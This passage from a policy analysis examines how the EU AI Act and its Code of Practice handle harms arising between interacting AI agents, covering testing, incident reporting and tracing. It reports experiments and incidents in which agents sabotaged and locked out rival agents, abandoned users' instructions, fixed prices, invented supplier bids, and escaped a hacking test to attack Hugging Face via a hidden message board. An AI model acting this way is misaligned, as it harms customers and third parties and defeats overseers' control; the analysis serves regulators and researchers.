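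Case 1 is harder for sector regulators. A medicines authority could limit how much each hospital may order during a shortage, and the limit would work equally well for human buyers and agents. But the hospitals in Case 1 empty the wholesalers' shelves by the next day, perhaps before the authority knows that anything is wrong. Medicine buyers also do not all trade through one exchange that can stop every order at once. To prevent the shortage, someone would have to anticipate how the agents will react to one another before hospitals start relying on them.

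## Can providers test for harms that arise only between agents?

In May 2026, Gardhouse and Oueslati criticised the Code for giving no guidance on how to mitigate harms that arise only between agents, or on whether model providers are responsible for them. A provider that wants to test for these harms therefore has to decide for itself which agents to test together and what result would be good enough.

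### Three questions for the AI Office

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to issue guidance, because the obligations for providers of systemic-risk models already apply. They asked the Office three questions:

- What must a provider's risk assessment cover when others can foreseeably build its model into agents?
- What does adequate mitigation of loss of control look like for agents?
- How should providers address risks that emerge only when agents interact, where no single model output is harmful in isolation?

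The AI Office does not appear to have answered any of them directly. A few weeks earlier, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that the Office was still assessing the new risks from agents. His headline came from a remark by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner.

The European Commission's help-desk answer on agents comes closest to answering this question, because it cites the Code's entry on interactions with other AI systems. But it doesn't specify how many agents to test together or whose agents to include. In April 2026, the answer ended by describing the Commission's thinking as preliminary. The Commission has since added the postponed dates for high-risk systems but hasn't changed that ending.

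Since then, the Commission has mostly worked on other parts of the Code. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Office could use such a request to ask what a provider knows about interacting agents, but the public description doesn't suggest that it did. The Office has also presented the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop about who is qualified and independent enough to evaluate models.

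The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, covers who inside a provider should oversee, own, monitor and check the management of systemic risk. It does not address Gardhouse and Oueslati's question of how far the provider is responsible for what happens between its model and somebody else's.

The Commission's announcement of enforcement in July was no more specific. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, it listed the four specified risks and threats to fundamental rights as examples of large-scale harm, but did not mention interaction. These were only examples, so the omission does not show that the Commission considers interaction risks outside the law. The Act's scientific panel, which now has 60 members and has held its first meeting,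 could also raise interaction risks with signatories.

### What a test of one model can miss

A signatory that considers collusion relevant to a systemic risk can test its model's propensity to collude. Nugteren objects that such tests measure the tendencies of individual models and cannot detect dynamics that exist only when models interact. This is slightly too strong, because even a simple test for collusion needs some kind of partner for the model to collude with. But that partner may behave very differently from the agents the model will meet in use.

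Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a clear example of the gap between individual and group performance. Researchers asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two investments or two job candidates, by discussing them and then voting. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have led the group to choose the other.

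A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A developer that tested each of those other models alone would have concluded that it could handle such decisions, and would have missed that groups running on it usually failed to choose correctly.

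Safety can fail in a similar way. Nugteren cites 2024 research by Jones and colleagues, who found that combinations of models can produce harmful results even when each model is safe alone.

The number of agents matters too. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between 10 and 80 agents tried to build a computer game together. With two older models, the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the game fell steeply as the group grew, so a test with two agents would not have revealed how badly 80 would do.

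Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents started work on the game together, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In a separate experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they set up programs that checked the queue 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

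Something similar happens with the purchasing agents in Case 1. Their model's provider could test for the problem without anyone's permission, because it needs only many copies of its own model and a simulated wholesaler. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different instructions and histories and will not all run on Claude. A simulation with identical copies may exaggerate the danger, so the provider should also vary the agents' instructions.

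### The number of possible combinations

Testing a model with other companies' models is harder. If 20 models are in wide use, they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Those figures assume that each model behaves in only one way, but its behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and task. If each agent in a pair can have any of five sets of instructions, every pair has 25 versions. With ten possible tasks, the 190 pairs require 47,500 tests. Evaluators also have to repeat each test many times, because agents behave differently from one run to the next.

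Any one provider would have less to test than these numbers suggest, because it needs to test only combinations that include its own model. That leaves 19 pairs and 171 groups of three, plus groups made up of copies of that model. The provider could begin with the rival models that its customers use most. Nobody expects a provider to test even a single model with every possible prompt, so the number of combinations is a reason to choose a good sample rather than skip the tests.

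Test results also go out of date, which is a harder problem to solve. A provider might test its model thoroughly with a rival's, and then the rival might release a new version the next month. The provider might not know that its old results no longer hold, and it cannot test its model in advance with one that does not exist yet.

### Testing kinds of situation

Nugteren accepts that providers cannot test a model with every agent it might interact with. She suggests testing types of situations instead: competitive pressure, conflicting instructions, and coordination with systems that have different objectives. For a purchasing agent, these might be a shortage in which several agents compete for the same stock, an order that contradicts another agent's order, and a negotiation with a wholesaler's agent designed to sell as much as possible.

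A provider could use a copy of its own model as the partner, a publicly available rival model, or a scripted partner that follows fixed rules. Anthropic used scripted partners to test how well its models cope with an unreliable source. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out which scout was lying.

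In the route-choosing task, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the scout gave false information more often, while the less capable Sonnet models fell to 62%. Tests like this are cheap and easy to repeat, and a provider can run them without a rival's cooperation. But a scripted scout doesn't change its approach when the agent stops acting on that information. A provider would need an adaptive partner agent to find harms that build up as two agents react to each other, as in Case 2.

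Nugteren also wants providers to document how a model behaves under competitive and cooperative pressure, which communication protocols it uses and what the limits of its actions are. If a provider has not tested the model with other agents, it should say so. A hospital that read this would at least know that it had to run its own tests or limit what the agent could do.

A provider could comply with that last request by adding one sentence, without running any tests. Beyond documentation, Nugteren recommends that the Commission require interaction-focused testing where people will foreseeably deploy agents together, including in shared "sandboxes" where several providers' models interact. She also recommends piloting the methods before writing them into technical standards, since they are still new. None of this is explicitly required today, but a provider could do most of it voluntarily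 under the Code.

### Experiments on conflict between agents

Hammond and colleagues wrote in their February 2025 report that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation. They also ran some early experiments on how systems interact. In the driving simulation, two models with different road conventions blocked an ambulance. In another, they studied how falsehoods and bias can spread as information passes through a network of AI systems. These experiments showed that interaction failures were possible, but the driving models had special training that made a clash likely.

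In August 2026, Anthropic published a more realistic test of conflict, based on behaviour it had observed in real use. Researchers told three agents running on the same model to rewrite the same piece of software in another programming language, and assigned each a different one. None of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

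Every model tested soon treated the other agents as deliberate saboteurs and began to sabotage them in return. Agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the computer and disguised their own code as a rival's. Some episodes ended when one agent took control by force or the others gave up. In other episodes, the agents worked out that they simply had conflicting orders, agreed to stop and asked for a human to decide.

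Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. This complicates Hammond and colleagues' expectation that conflict may get worse as agents become more skilled. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster.

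The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. If older models fight more than the newest ones, such conflicts are harder to fit into that definition. A supporter of coverage could answer that a more capable agent can do more damage in the minutes before a truce.

Agents can also reach a truce that their users don't want. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which of their three programming languages performed best, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. An evaluator who counted only truces would record these episodes as successes.

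### Experiments on collusion

Anthropic's researchers tested collusion with a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same amount. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

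Competition law clearly covers explicit agreements between agents, but it may not cover silent price-matching. Both harm customers, and a provider that searched only the agents' messages would miss the price-matching.

All the agents in that game ran on models from one company, and Anthropic thinks their similarity makes collusion easier. Vending-Bench Arena, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, can include models from competing companies. According to Futurism, each agent manages its own vending machine at the same location, which leads to price wars. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in this test.

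Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later contest between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed to fix prices. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Both models can therefore form cartels, though with so few runs, chance could explain part of the difference between them.

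Providers can change this kind of behaviour through training, at least in part. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that Anthropic traced the cartels in the Arena to training that taught the model to run a business and training that taught it to resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

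Opus 4.8 formed four cartels in Andon Labs' other simulations, which suggests that the remedy did not work everywhere. That is a good reason to test several kinds of situation, as Nugteren proposes. Anthropic caused the behaviour through training and could reduce it the same way, which weakens the claim that model providers can do nothing about interaction.

Other researchers are developing ways to measure collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) examines agents that are supposed to cooperate on tasks modelled on hospitals, software development and workplace logistics. The researchers add a secret channel and check whether ordinary models collude without being prompted to. A language model reads the agents' messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers also ask whether scoring messages is enough or whether they need to measure the agents' actions, since agents might discuss a plan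 without carrying it out.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) uses two simulated games to test whether agents accept secret tools that would give them an unfair advantage. The study repeats each offer in five batches and runs each game with three random seeds. The smaller models ran on a single high-end graphics processor, so cost is not a good reason for a company that trains frontier models to skip such tests.

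### How far the experiments apply to real use

Every result so far comes from an artificial setting. *Colosseum* warns that models may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. A model might avoid collusion in an obvious test but collude in a real market. It might also collude in a simulation because it treats the exercise as a harmless game, yet behave properly with real customers.

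One remedy is to test agents in more natural conditions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Sap and colleagues) describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts and lasting memory, and could run commands on a computer. Some researchers used the agents normally, and others tried to make them fail. Such a study can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but it is hard to repeat exactly each time a provider releases a new model.

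Agents have also interacted in tests whose designers did not intend them to. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, used hidden channels to coordinate a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their written reasoning, some agents cited their peers' actions as grounds for continuing. But Anderson notes that agents probably found the others' message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group changed their behaviour.

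He still concludes that testing a single agent cannot show how a large group would develop or what it could do. The evidence on what groups can do is mixed. When Anthropic used agents to search open-source software for security flaws, 45 cooperating agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the cooperating agents processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws they found were in parts of the software that the other agents had not been told to search. Within the same parts, the two methods were about equally efficient. A provider that wants to know whether cooperation makes its agents more dangerous has to adjust for similar differences in how much text the agents process and where they are told to search.

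### What signatories test and publish

A safety framework can follow the Code closely and still include little about interactions between AI systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the Code. The template mentions collusion and conflict with other AI systems in a list of model propensities to consider, and interactions with other AI in a list of circumstances. Its key risks are the four that every signatory must assess. No signatory has to adopt the template, and METR says the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

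Developers' tests are easier to see in system cards, the reports they publish on how they tested a model. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card, apart from some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on these risks and has an interest in pointing out the gap. Anderson's count is slightly too low, since an earlier Anthropic system card has a section on multi-agent search. But that section is in the capabilities chapter, so it does little to weaken his point.

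Developers mostly publish information about how well agents perform. Systematic tests of whether a model colludes, escalates conflicts or fails to coordinate are largely missing from system cards. Tests with other companies' agents are also largely missing, except in the Arena. Anthropic published its experiments with conflicting orders and price-fixing in a separate research article.

A performance test can even reward behaviour that would worry a safety evaluator. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports results on Vending-Bench, where an agent tries to make as much money as possible. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 later set a record on the benchmark while inventing bids from suppliers, ignoring refunds and breaking truces. A reader who saw only the final balance would think the model had improved.

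Signatories may run these tests even though system cards do not include them. Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office and may publish only a summary, so the Office may have seen evidence that the public has not. Failing to run the tests would not necessarily breach the Code, because it lists interaction only as a source of risk.

### Case 2: what each provider could find out

In Case 2, a coding agent eventually persuades a reviewing agent, built on another provider's model, to approve software with a serious security flaw. Neither provider could know in advance which model the other agent would use. But a provider that offers a model for coding can foresee that some customers will have another AI check the code, and a provider that offers a model for code review can foresee that an AI will have written much of the code.

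The coding model's provider could test its own model with a scripted reviewer that rejects every submission. The provider would start with code that has a known flaw and record after each rejection whether the agent had changed the code, the explanation or both. If the agent increasingly rewrote the explanation and left the flaw in place, the provider would have found its own model's part of the problem.

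The reviewing model's provider could submit the same flawed code many times, improving the explanation each time, then submit it without an explanation and compare the results. If the reviewing agent approved the code much more often with an explanation, the provider would have found that agent's part in the harm, which is that explanations can persuade it to approve flawed code.

A model could pass an ordinary test and still fail over repeated rounds. Suppose the reviewing agent wrongly approves flawed code in 2% of single reviews, a rate its provider considers acceptable. If the rounds are independent and pᵢ is the chance of a wrong approval in round i, the chance that the flaw gets through within n rounds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The table compares a reviewer whose error rate stays at 2% with one whose error rate rises by one percentage point per round as the explanations improve.

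| Rounds | Error rate stays at 2% | Error rate rises by one point per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 18% | 49% |
| 20 | 33% | 92% |

The error rates are invented, and real rounds would not be fully independent, because a reviewer that remembers earlier rejections might become stricter or more lenient. Still, the reviewing model's provider could calculate the middle column without knowing anything about the other model. The provider would only need to realise that a coding agent might resubmit its work 20 times.

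The last column depends on both models, because it reflects how quickly one learns to persuade the other. The provider could estimate that column by using a rival's publicly available coding model as the partner, much as Andon Labs puts competing companies' models in one market. The estimate would give reasonable warning about today's coding models but might not apply to next year's.

Each provider could then document its findings. The coding model's provider might report how often its model changed only the explanation after repeated rejections, and the reviewing model's provider might report the rate of wrong approvals after one, five and twenty rounds. Both could add that they had not tested the two models together. These findings would help the software company only if they appeared in the documentation that providers give to firms building on their models, since the Model Report goes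 to the AI Office.

With that information, the software company could send any change to a human engineer after three rejections, or hide the coding agent's explanations from the reviewer. It could also test the two agents together under its actual conditions, which neither provider can do. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends that organisations that control several agents combine simulations with staged tests, in which the possible harm increases gradually. The company could start by giving both agents old software with known flaws, and let them work on software for banks and hospitals only after they reliably caught those flaws.

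## Can an incident among several agents be traced and reported?

Testing will not catch every harm caused by interacting agents, so regulators also depend on providers to report incidents. A provider of a systemic-risk model may have to report an incident even if another company's agent contributed to the harm, and it does not first have to establish which agent was at fault. But the provider has to notice that its model played a part, which is hard when every agent worked as intended.

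### What model providers must report

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

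Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Commitment 9 of the Code sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. The table compares the Code's deadlines with those for providers of high-risk systems, who report under *Article 73* of the Act. The Article 73 deadlines come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

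| Type of harm | Model providers that signed the Code | Providers of high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

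A signatory's reporting deadline runs from the day it learns that its model was involved. It must report if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model directly or indirectly led to the harm. In Case 2, a coding agent persuades a reviewing agent to approve software with a security flaw. If criminals then used the flaw to break into a bank, each model's provider would have five days to report after learning that its own model was involved. Neither could refuse to report because the other's model had also contributed.

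The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events that led to it, the model's involvement and the provider's response. The root-cause analysis can come later, and must describe the model's outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs. The signatory updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final version within 60 days of resolving it. If the signatory lacks some of the information, it records that.

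The requirement to describe inputs is useful when agents interact directly, because one agent's output is the other's input. In Case 2, the reviewing model received every version of the code and every explanation. If its provider kept those records, it could reconstruct much of the exchange without help from the coding model's provider, but it still would not know why the coding agent kept rewriting its explanations.

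Case 1 is different because the hospitals' purchasing agents never exchange messages. Their common provider could see the surge in orders, but might not connect it with patients falling ill weeks later. The Code requires signatories to check media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. But a newspaper story about empty pharmacies might not mention AI, and the reporting deadline would not start until somebody at the provider made the connection.

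Samwald and colleagues anticipate part of this problem in recital (j) of the Code. They warn that information about an incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of the harm. Signatories must therefore track relevant information before an incident occurs, and keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

### Two reporting channels

Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

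Nugteren argues that this arrangement splits the evidence in two ways. First, model providers report to the AI Office and system providers to national authorities, so different authorities can hold the information about a model's tendencies and the information about how a company deployed it. Second, when several providers' systems cause harm together, each provider reports only what is in its own logs. She concludes that no single authority receives all the evidence.

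The split between authorities is less serious than she suggests. Under Article 73(11), national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so both kinds of report should reach the same institution. Somebody there would still have to recognise that a report from a software firm in Spain and one from a model provider in California describe the same event.

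Nugteren's point about logs is stronger. Two accurate reports can leave out the cause if it lies in how the agents responded to each other. If only one provider realises that its model was involved, the Commission receives only that provider's account.

### The draft guidelines on Article 73

The European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), two of whom work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, criticised the draft for being designed around a single system and a single failure. They want the Commission to state explicitly that unexpected behaviour can arise from interaction between AI systems.

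Under the European Commission's draft, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. Indirect causes count too, such as a faulty scan analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. This test identifies both agents as causes in Case 2, because the flaw would not have reached users if either had been absent. In Case 1, the shortage would still have happened if any one hospital's purchasing agent had been removed, so no single agent seems to be a cause. The result changes if the test is applied to the model that all the agents run on. The test can therefore identify a shared model as a cause more easily than a single agent.

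The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. None of the purchasing agents in Case 1 deviates, since each orders as its hospital would want. However, the Commission includes "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples, so the agents' behaviour as a group could count.

The Commission could answer much of the criticism with wording from its own footnotes, where it quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident. That definition covers "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events". The Commission also writes that it wants to align with the OECD's framework where possible.

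Fernández Ashman and her co-authors raise a similar objection about cumulative harm. They argue that the draft would not clearly require reporting of a cyberattack like the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split its operation into tasks for Claude that each looked innocent. But a signatory to the Code would probably have to report such an attack, because the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and asks for the chain of events, which can consist of many small steps.

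The Commission says its draft guidelines do not cover reports under Article 55, so the criticism does not directly concern model providers. But both reporting duties use the same definition of a serious incident, so model providers could cite a narrow interpretation for systems to argue for a narrow one for models. Commission guidelines do not bind companies, so Fernández Ashman and colleagues are wrong to call these legally binding from August 2026.

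Companies could comment on the draft until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published that version, so it is not yet clear whether it accepted any of these criticisms.

### How hard it is to find the responsible agent

Even with complete logs, it can be hard to work out which agent caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), as Nugteren reports. Human experts read the logs of tasks that several agents had attempted together and failed, and marked the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. When AI models were tested against the experts' answers, they identified the agent 53.5% of the time and the step only 14.2% of the time.

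The experts also found the work difficult. They needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to agree on their answers, and marked 15% to 30% of the cases as uncertain. The models may therefore have scored low partly because some questions have no clear answer. In Case 2, for example, the decisive mistake could be either the coding agent's first misleading explanation or the reviewing agent's approval.

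Nugteren infers that providers cannot reasonably diagnose such failures on their own, which is a fair conclusion about root causes. But a signatory's duty to report depends on whether its model was involved, which is much easier to establish than which agent made the decisive error. The results are also from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

Tracing is much easier when agents leave public records, as an incident in 2026 shows. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), they stored results there, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions.

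Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. They did not need OpenAI's logs because the agents worked on a public site and identified themselves as agents. The wholesalers in Case 1 would have neither a public site to examine nor agents that identified themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test of their hacking abilities. Two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident. METR found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

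OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI found the unreleased model did most of the work. OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent than many other models and to collaborate more with other agents. The agents eventually downloaded source code and other information from Hugging Face.

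This incident was easy to trace because one company, OpenAI, ran all the agents and held all their logs. Even so, OpenAI took until 20 July to conclude that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which took place between 11 and 13 July and which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI later said that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*.

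OpenAI has signed the Code, and the attack fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, it had until 25 July to report. It announced the incident publicly on 21 July. Commission officials said OpenAI had informed them before that announcement, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did not say whether it had submitted a formal report.

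It is less clear whether the law itself required a report. The Act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any other reading. To be reportable, a breach that harmed nobody's health and left infrastructure intact would have to count as serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. Under the draft guidelines on Article 73, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it as intended, but Hugging Face could still use the source code after the agents copied it. Theft of personal data might fit the definition more easily, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

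The same uncertainty affects other incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had submitted no formal report about a separate incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. It added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

### Whether the duty covers models under internal test

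The Act exempts research, testing and development, and lawyers dispute whether this exemption covers the attack on Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. He added that the law's drafters had not foreseen such escapes.

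An unnamed Commission official took a different view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

That comparison makes practical sense, since people outside a test need protection whether or not the model is on sale. It is weaker as an interpretation of the law, because Chapter V places duties on companies that put models on the market, and an accidental escape does not obviously count as putting a model on the market.

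The Code gives the Commission some support for requiring reports of incidents that occur before a model's release. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the recitals expressly define to include development before release. They must also finish their safety frameworks at least two weeks before releasing a model, so some of their commitments clearly begin earlier. But the recitals refer to development "before and after a model has been placed on the market", which could cover only models that are eventually released, and the Code cannot extend the Act.

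A better argument for coverage rests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in a version with safeguards. For assessing systemic risk, Samwald and colleagues count different versions of a model as the same model, including versions with few or no safety measures. If the public version was on the EU market in July, the version in the test belonged to a model that the Act already regulated. That version's part in the attack would then be enough to require a report, even though the unreleased model carried out most of the attack. Scannell could reply that the exemption still covers the test itself.

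This argument would not work for an incident involving only unreleased models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A company might also use an unreleased model for its own work, for example by running hundreds of agents to write its software, and would then have difficulty calling this a test. The Act's exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk, and the Code requires signatories' safety frameworks to take account of models they are developing or using as well as those they sell. The company could still argue that it had never placed the model on the market. Neither the Commission nor the courts appear to have settled the point.

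### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office could not yet impose fines when it learned of the attack. Commission officials said in late July that they were in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and might follow up more formally. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests.

They did so after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Mondaq notes that the Commission had not publicly named the recipients of its first requests.

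*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's security questions include whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Better containment would have prevented the attack, however many agents took part. But it would not help with agents that customers deliberately connect to the outside world, like those in Case 1.

In September, the Commission also confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the agents on DseWiki and was examining it. So at least one incident involving many agents has gone through the formal reporting channel. ABC Color reports that a spokesman declined to say when the report had arrived. The AI Office has not announced that either company broke the law.

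### Joint investigations

Nugteren wants the Commission and the AI Office to develop guidance on joint investigations by providers whose systems cause harm together. The guidance would set out when providers must cooperate, the minimum information they must share, and what the AI Office does when an incident crosses borders. She proposes testing the procedures in voluntary pilots first.

In Case 2, such an investigation could replay the exchange between the two agents and check whether the reviewing agent would have approved the code without the explanations. Neither model's provider could replay the exchange alone.

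*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated their incident together without any such guidance. But they were attacker and victim, and it was clear whose agents had caused the harm. Two providers have less reason to be open when each hopes to blame the other.

Fear of punishment could make this worse. Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, warns that companies may hide problems if a report automatically leads to penalties or shutdowns. The Code partly addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This statement does not stop the AI Office from using what it learns, and probably should not stop it, because a provider that neglected its duties should not escape a fine by reporting the resulting incident.

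Joint investigations would also need expertise at the AI Office, and Nugteren recommends that the Office hire specialists in multi-agent systems. It was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

### Agent identifiers and shared logs

Investigators first need to know which agents took part. Nugteren therefore proposes that agents carry verifiable identifiers and European standards bodies write common rules for identifying agents and recording what they do. She draws on *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) by Chan and colleagues, and mentions technical approaches such as secure digital identities, a unique identifier for each running copy of an agent, and activity logs that outsiders can audit.

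In Case 1, if each hospital agent's identifier also named the underlying model, a wholesaler could warn the model's provider before stock ran out. An identifier that named only the agent would add little, because the wholesaler already knows which hospital placed each order.

Identifiers show only who took part in an incident. To establish what happened, Nugteren wants structured logs detailed enough to reconstruct a sequence of interactions, with more detail and longer retention where the risk is higher. These logs would contain business secrets and sometimes personal data, so companies could not share them freely. It might work for each company to keep its own logs in a common format and hand over the relevant part after an incident. The Code already encourages signatories to agree on how to share risk information while protecting what is sensitive.

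In Case 2, the software company that uses both agents could keep the shared log, since every message between them passes through its systems. No company in Case 3 can see all the agents' interactions, because the agents that move businesses' cash between banks come from dozens of suppliers and respond only to interest rates and outflows. The banks' withdrawal records would probably be more useful than any agent's log.

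Someone who wants to misuse an agent can remove or fake its identifier. A system of identifiers would therefore work best for accidents among companies that follow the rules, which would still cover all three cases.

### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders sometimes notice a pattern before any provider does, as researchers did with DseWiki. Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft guidelines give users, researchers and civil-society groups no structured way to report incidents. Nugteren makes the same criticism and asks the AI Office to accept substantiated notifications from all three.

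The Code goes further than the draft. Signatories must make it easier for users, companies that build on their models and other third parties to report serious incidents to the signatory or the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". It is unclear whether a signatory without such a channel must create one.

The AI Office has opened several channels of its own since the criticism appeared. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three:

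- A complaints tool is open to anyone, but it does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers.
- A whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider, such as its engineers and contractors.
- Companies that build systems on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect that the model's provider has broken the rules.

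In Case 1, an engineer at the model's provider could use the whistleblower tool, and the software firms that built the purchasing agents could complain about the provider. The wholesalers, who would probably notice the strange orders first, could not use any of the three channels. They could still write to the AI Office or the provider, but neither would have a clear duty to investigate.
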